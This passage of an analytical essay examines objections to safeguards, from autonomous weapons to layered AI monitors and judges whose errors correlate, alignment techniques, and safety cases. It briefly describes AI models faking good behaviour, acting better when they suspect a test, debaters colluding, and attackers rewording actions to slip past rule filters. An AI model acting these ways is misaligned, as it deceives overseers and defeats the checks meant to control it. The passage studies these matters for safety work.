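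Baker concedes that an invisible wrong is still a wrong, since a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody catches him. Invisibility is a better argument against relying on a ban that nobody can verify than against the moral claim. Rosert and Sauer answer the charge of vagueness by noting that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, yet the laws of war depend on them. They answer the objection that the dead are dead whoever killed them by saying that the manner of killing also matters to the society that does it. They argue that this society may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no individual has to bear the burden of killing. This prediction is plausible, but evidence could count against it.

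Even people who accept the objection have to decide how much human involvement is enough. An officer who picks each target clearly makes the decision. One who releases a weapon over a small area for ten minutes arguably does, and one who releases it over a whole country for a year probably doesn't. The ICRC reports that some experts doubt there is a clear point at which the decision passes to the machine, and would instead set a minimum level of human control. Where to set that minimum is a threshold dispute, but measuring the weapon's error rate won't settle it.

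### Changing the objection when accuracy improves

If autonomous weapons stopped mistaking civilians for combatants, a critic who opposed them because of those mistakes would have to either accept them or oppose them for another reason. Rosert and Sauer shared the concern about civilians but thought the argument had a "possible expiration date", so in 2019 they recommended that campaigners put dignity first before better technology forced them to.

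One of their reasons for making the dignity argument is moral. An argument only about civilians implies that killing combatants with these weapons is acceptable, but combatants have dignity too. Another reason is tactical, since technical progress can't refute the dignity argument and the public responds strongly to it. This explains why a campaign would want to use the argument, but it isn't a reason to believe it.

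A critic can legitimately change objections if they admit that the old one no longer applies, defend the new one on its merits, and accept its implications. The dignity objection, for example, applies to weapons that target people but gives little reason to ban a system that shoots down missiles. It is unfair to tell engineers that fewer mistakes would be enough and then reject the weapon when they succeed. Asking critics in advance whether they would accept a perfect weapon makes their position clear, and Rosert and Sauer had already answered that question in print.

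Many opponents raise both kinds of objection at once. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) objects that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure a moral line. He also compares autonomous weapons to poison, which he says states banned because nobody can predict or contain whom it kills. Making the weapons more predictable would answer the comparison with poison but not the moral objection.

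The ICRC has changed its emphasis in the opposite direction. Its 2018 report described the objections that don't depend on the technology as the enduring ones. Its 2026 position paper leaves ethical concerns outside its scope, though it says states must address them as well as the law. Its August working paper bases the case for banning weapons that target people mainly on legal violations, misuse and proliferation. Governments may find that case easier to discuss, but more accurate weapons would weaken part of it. The ICRC still makes the moral case. Its president and the UN Secretary-General warned in August of "crossing a moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Neither case overcame American and Russian opposition in November, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)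 reports.

### Who has the authority to set an AI system's values?

AI safeguards can also face objections that don't depend on how well they work. Owuamanam reports that Pope Leo XIV, in his May 2026 encyclical, does not accept that aligning AI with human values is enough, and asks whose values they are. The Pope suggests that a morality decided by a few people is not yet a shared one.

Suppose that a company trains a model with RLHF and the model follows the chosen raters' values perfectly. The Pope's question still applies, because it is about the choice of values. It is less clear what would answer it. If the objection is that the values are too narrow, the company could consult people from many more cultures, and the dispute would be about how many and how well. If the objection is that a company has no right to settle such questions for everyone, even a perfect survey of humanity wouldn't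 help, and the company would need some kind of authority or consent.

A lack of consent can't rule out a safeguard by itself. Simpson and Müller point out that if nobody could impose a risk on others, many ordinary activities would be forbidden. Consent can also justify less than it seems to. Sparrow discusses the claim that civilians in a war zone would rather face autonomous weapons than soldiers. Even if they would, he thinks their consent is in many ways coerced, because the army is threatening them with something worse. Every available model comes with some company's values, so people who accept one company's choice may not have given meaningful consent either.

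Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt strict controls on who can possess powerful AI models because the controls would need cooperation between countries and could threaten personal liberty. A treaty might secure that cooperation, but the threat to liberty could be even greater if the controls worked perfectly.

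## What should follow when a category objection holds, or when nobody can tell?

If a category objection holds, the safeguard can't do a particular job. The people who depend on it can then replace it, restrict it to jobs it can do, or keep it and add other safeguards to catch what it misses. Replacing it requires something better, and restricting it means giving up part of what they wanted. Adding safeguards seems to avoid both problems, which is probably why it is popular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, as a core principle of risk management. It also reports that attackers still get past AI developers' safeguards at a high rate.

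### When do extra layers help?

Whether adding layers of protection helps depends on how often the layers fail on the same cases. A family that buys two more smoke alarms is no safer from carbon monoxide, because none of the alarms detects it.

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose 5% of cases defeat all three for a common reason, such as a language that none of them handles. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining cases. If those remaining misses are independent, all three miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01%, of cases.

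| Number of safeguards | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if 5% of cases defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind can't get below the shared 5%. Layering therefore answers a category objection only if some of the other layers don't share the flaw.

Engineers in other fields do the same calculation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a small common cause can dominate the risk. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. A common cause that disables both once in 10,000 times makes a joint failure about 100 times as likely.

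### How often do AI safeguards fail together?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One layer was a list of 174 rules that check the action's text for suspicious patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. The results below are for 560 actions that the layers should have stopped.

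| Layers | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding a second judge halved the misses, while adding the rules cut them to about an eighth. The rules were the less accurate layer, but they mostly failed on different actions from the first judge.

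That result doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Somebody who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, which leaves the judge as the only remaining layer. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set they were not written for, which mostly involved cloud services and software infrastructure.

Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. When Yang added a pack of extra rules, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but any three of the judges together had already caught every action the new rules caught. A developer who measured only the rule layer would have reported progress without noticing this overlap.

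Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model errs 10% of the time, they err together 1% of the time when ρ is 0, 4.6% when it is 0.4, and 10% when it is 1. Yang's two judges had a correlation of about 0.43.

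Using models from different families, an obvious remedy, hardly helped in Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 models. They obtained verdicts from the models' internal activity in two ways. With one, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models can easily outweigh a small gain in independence.

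Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. It gives about 2.2 votes for the nine judges. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could never raise the number above about 2.6.

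All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

A panel can still be useful when its judges are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 judges that were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, and the panel still outperformed each individual judge. In Kohli's tests, the best judge roughly matched the panel on one set of items and beat it on two others. Each developer has to measure whether a panel is worth its cost.

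The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by all the judges remains after averaging and looks like consensus, so detecting it requires an outside check or further assumptions.

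Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that takes little work. They ask two models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and the check detects it without an answer key. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. In the researchers' illustration, the check finds 6 of the 10 errors that two models share.

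For methods of training safe models, the evidence is still mostly theoretical. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged that five of the conditions would threaten all three techniques that are easiest to adopt: RLHF, its variant with AI raters, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. One condition is that judging work is about as hard as doing it, and another is that models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.

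Two other techniques looked more complementary. Debate between AI systems might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, doesn't depend on debaters but might miss early deception. The only condition in Dung and Mai's table that clearly threatens both techniques is a model carrying over its safety training to new situations in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It can identify where failures might coincide but not how likely they are to do so.

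If the objection to RLHF is that raters can't judge very difficult work, adding a monitor whose alarms go to reviewers who can't judge it either will not answer the objection. Software that limits what the model can do might, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the work.

### How critics go wrong

In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized writers on public policy for comparing existing institutions with an ideal one and condemning them for falling short. He called this the nirvana approach and contrasted it with comparing "alternative real institutional arrangements", in the passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023). He was criticizing a fellow economist, Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Demsetz thought Arrow had found fault with free enterprise without fully explaining why a government or non-profit agency would do better.

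*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) finds the same mistake in various proposals for governing AI. One source is algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer people's decisions even when machines make better ones. For example, a critic who rejects an AI monitor because it misses 5% of harmful actions should find out how many the human reviewers would miss.

A stronger argument about AI also depends on perfection. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument from an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI is uncontrollable. He argues that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done that with complex software, so he concludes that the problem is effectively unsolvable.

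Yampolskiy's argument gives good grounds for doubting a guarantee, but a system without a guarantee isn't certain to fail. If the chance of disaster were 0.01% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a century would be 99%. At 1% a year, it would be 37%. Nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe, so Yampolskiy has a reason to tolerate very little risk, but whether anyone can meet that standard depends on actual failure rates. His argument would be stronger with a premise about those rates, or about why even minor bugs would eventually be fatal.

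Critics can also raise the standard after each repair. For example, a team might cut its filter's misses from 4% to 3%, as the critic asked, only for the critic to ask for 2%. Sometimes the critic has learned something that justifies the change, such as that attackers can retry without limit. But if the critic keeps raising the standard without such a reason, the team has no way to satisfy the objection.

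### How defenders go wrong

A defender can always promise one more adjustment, which is hard to refute because each failure concerns only the settings tried so far. The claim that prompt injection can be "stopped" is a version of this promise. According to Security on Screen's *Mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches, NCSC warns*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre challenged such claims and advised reducing the risk and impact of attacks instead. A company that believes the claims may keep buying better filters while leaving its AI agent with access to everything.

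Small successes make the promise more convincing. Yang's extra rules caught more harmful actions when tested alone, and a defender could sincerely have cited that result as evidence that the approach was working.

Some defenders of a proposal change its design but keep its name. When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's published limit on lying, it said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. There may be good reasons to treat coding models differently, but that exception makes the promise weaker than the one xAI had published, and the company should have defended it as a new promise.

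*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) handles a similar change well. It presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An earlier case from Google DeepMind relied on inability, the claim that a model lacks the skills to cause serious harm. The new case relies heavily on controls meant to prevent harm even if the model has those skills, and it states that many of the remaining doubts would defeat an argument from inability alone. Readers can therefore see that the old argument may have failed and judge the new one on its merits.

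### Has the critic refuted the safeguard or only the evidence for it?

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to attack an argument, both defined in *Pollock's undercutters and rebutters*. A rebutting reason is a reason to think the conclusion is false, and an undercutting reason is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion.

Suppose a family believes its alarm will warn of carbon monoxide because the alarm passed last week's test. A neighbour who says the alarm stayed silent during a carbon monoxide leak yesterday has rebutted the belief. A second neighbour, who points out that last week's test used smoke, has undercut it by showing that the test is no reason to trust the alarm to detect carbon monoxide. The alarm might still work, since it could be a combination alarm that detects both.

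Many objections to AI safeguards are undercutting ones, which weaken the evidence for a safeguard without showing that it fails. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though they may still be accurate. Correlated errors likewise undercut the argument that three layers together must miss only 0.1%, without showing that the true figure is too high. To establish a category objection, a critic needs a rebutting reason, one that shows the safeguard fails at every setting. An undercutting reason often leaves everyone unable to tell whether the design is flawed, and the right response is to look for better evidence before redesigning anything.

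Engineers who write safety cases use these ideas routinely. They call a doubt about the argument a defeater, and *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* divides defeaters into rebutting, undercutting and undermining ones, the last of which attack the premises. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say that engineers should investigate each doubt and record their reasoning. If they refute the doubt, the original argument stands. If they confirm it, they must change the argument, and possibly the system, unless they judge the risk suitably insignificant and explicitly accept the flaw as a residual risk.

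Until someone investigates a doubt, the part of the argument it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does everything that rests on that part. This puts the burden on the defender, who can't treat an unanswered objection as harmless. Bloomfield and colleagues also want developers to deliberately raise doubts about their own work to guard against confirmation bias.

The 2026 safety case that moved from inability to control also records what kind of answer each doubt needs. One doubt is that working with AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The table of doubts classes this as structural and not solvable with more evidence or better arguments. Another is that forbidden use may go undetected if safety and security teams restrict their own use of agents. The table classes that one as solvable with mitigation, perhaps more monitoring. These labels nearly separate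 category objections from threshold disputes, and an outside reviewer can challenge any of them.

### Settling a dispute of unclear kind

The two sides should agree on a standard, and on the conditions in which the safeguard must meet it, before anyone sees the results. In Yang's study, for example, one AI judge often sent harmful actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if that counts as catching them and 9.8% if it counts as failing to stop them. Switching between the two definitions reversed five of the study's conclusions. Yang reports every result both ways, but someone with a point to prove could have chosen the definition that supported it.

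They then need to find what would change their minds. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a method taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B that they also disagree about and on which both their views of A depend. The person who believes A would give it up if B were false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B were true. Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to test.

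Suppose a filter misses 4% of harmful cases with 50 training examples and 3% with 100, and the standard is 1%. A critic thinks the miss rate will level off at 2%. A defender thinks each doubling of the data will cut it by a quarter. Both views fit the two measurements exactly, but only the defender's implies that more data can bring the filter up to the standard.

| Training examples | Critic's forecast | Defender's forecast |
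|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| 800 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 1,600 | 2.1% | 0.95% |

A good crux would be whether the filter still misses more than 1.7% with 800 examples. If it does, the defender gives up on adding data, and if it doesn't, the critic drops the claim of a 2% floor. The critic could still suspect a floor of 1.1%, so the two might agree on a final test with 1,600 examples.

The test has to be large enough to tell the forecasts apart. With 500 harmful test cases, chance would typically shift the measured miss rate by about 0.6 percentage points, which is most of the gap between the forecasts for 800 examples. Using 10,000 cases would reduce the typical shift to about 0.14 points.

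They should also limit further tuning. Suppose that a filter is not good enough but has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If its makers adjust and retest it 20 times without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The limit could be a number of attempts, a date or a budget. A defender who reaches it has to stop relying on the promised repair, even though the filter may still be repairable in principle. Critics need a limit too, because they will eventually find a bad result if they try enough different measures.

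A case with a known answer helps show whether a bound can be trusted. Yang set bounds in advance for deciding whether the rules and the judges failed independently. The results didn't meet the main bound. All four pairings of the rules with a judge met a looser one, but so did two judges whose errors were clearly correlated, so the looser bound couldn't be trusted. Yang reported that independence was not established and did not look for a third bound that would give a more favorable answer.

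Sabien says that double crux requires humility, good faith, curiosity and a belief that a true answer exists, and a company facing a lawsuit may lack the first three. The two sides may also have no shared crux when the objection doesn't depend on performance. Someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill a person won't change their mind because of a miss rate. The two sides can still save time by discovering this early and arguing about the principle.

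### Which mistake costs more?

Sometimes people have to decide before the test is done. They then risk either abandoning a safeguard they could have repaired or relying on one they can't repair. The better choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Suppose that relying on an unrepairable safeguard would cause 90 units of harm, and abandoning a repairable one would cause 10. A third option is to restrict the safeguard's use while testing continues, for example by having a person approve risky actions. This would cause 3 units of harm whether or not the safeguard is repairable.

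| Choice | Cost if the flaw is in the settings | Cost if the flaw is in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on it while tuning | 0 | 90 |
| Restrict its use while testing | 3 | 3 |
| Abandon it | 10 | 0 |

If there is a 30% chance that the flaw is in the design, the expected loss is 27 from relying on the safeguard, 3 from restricting it and 7 from abandoning it. Restricting it is the best choice whenever that chance is between about 3% and 70%. So people who can't tell which kind of objection they face often don't need to know yet, provided they can restrict the safeguard with little loss.

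Restriction becomes less attractive the longer it lasts. At a loss of 3 units a month, four months of restriction lose more than wrongly abandoning the safeguard, which is another reason to set a deadline for tuning. If relying on an unrepairable safeguard could lose 9,000 units instead of 90, it would be the best choice only if the chance of a design flaw were below about one in 3,000. This is the sound part of Yampolskiy's point about second chances.

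A developer who stops relying on a safeguard can still leave it switched on. They can keep an imperfect monitor running and count any harm it catches as a bonus, while designing everything else as if the monitor were not there. This avoids most of the danger of relying on it wrongly, though the monitor still costs money to run and its presence may tempt people to relax.

The person who decides often doesn't bear all the losses. If a company would suffer only a tenth of the 90 units and the public the rest, relying on the safeguard minimises the company's own expected losses until the chance of a design flaw reaches 33%. When the public's losses are included, restriction is the better choice from about 3%. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) similarly objects that developers now select the categories of risk, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct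 is in question decides which risks society should tolerate. An outside body that set the standard and the deadline for repairs could take the public's 81 units into account.
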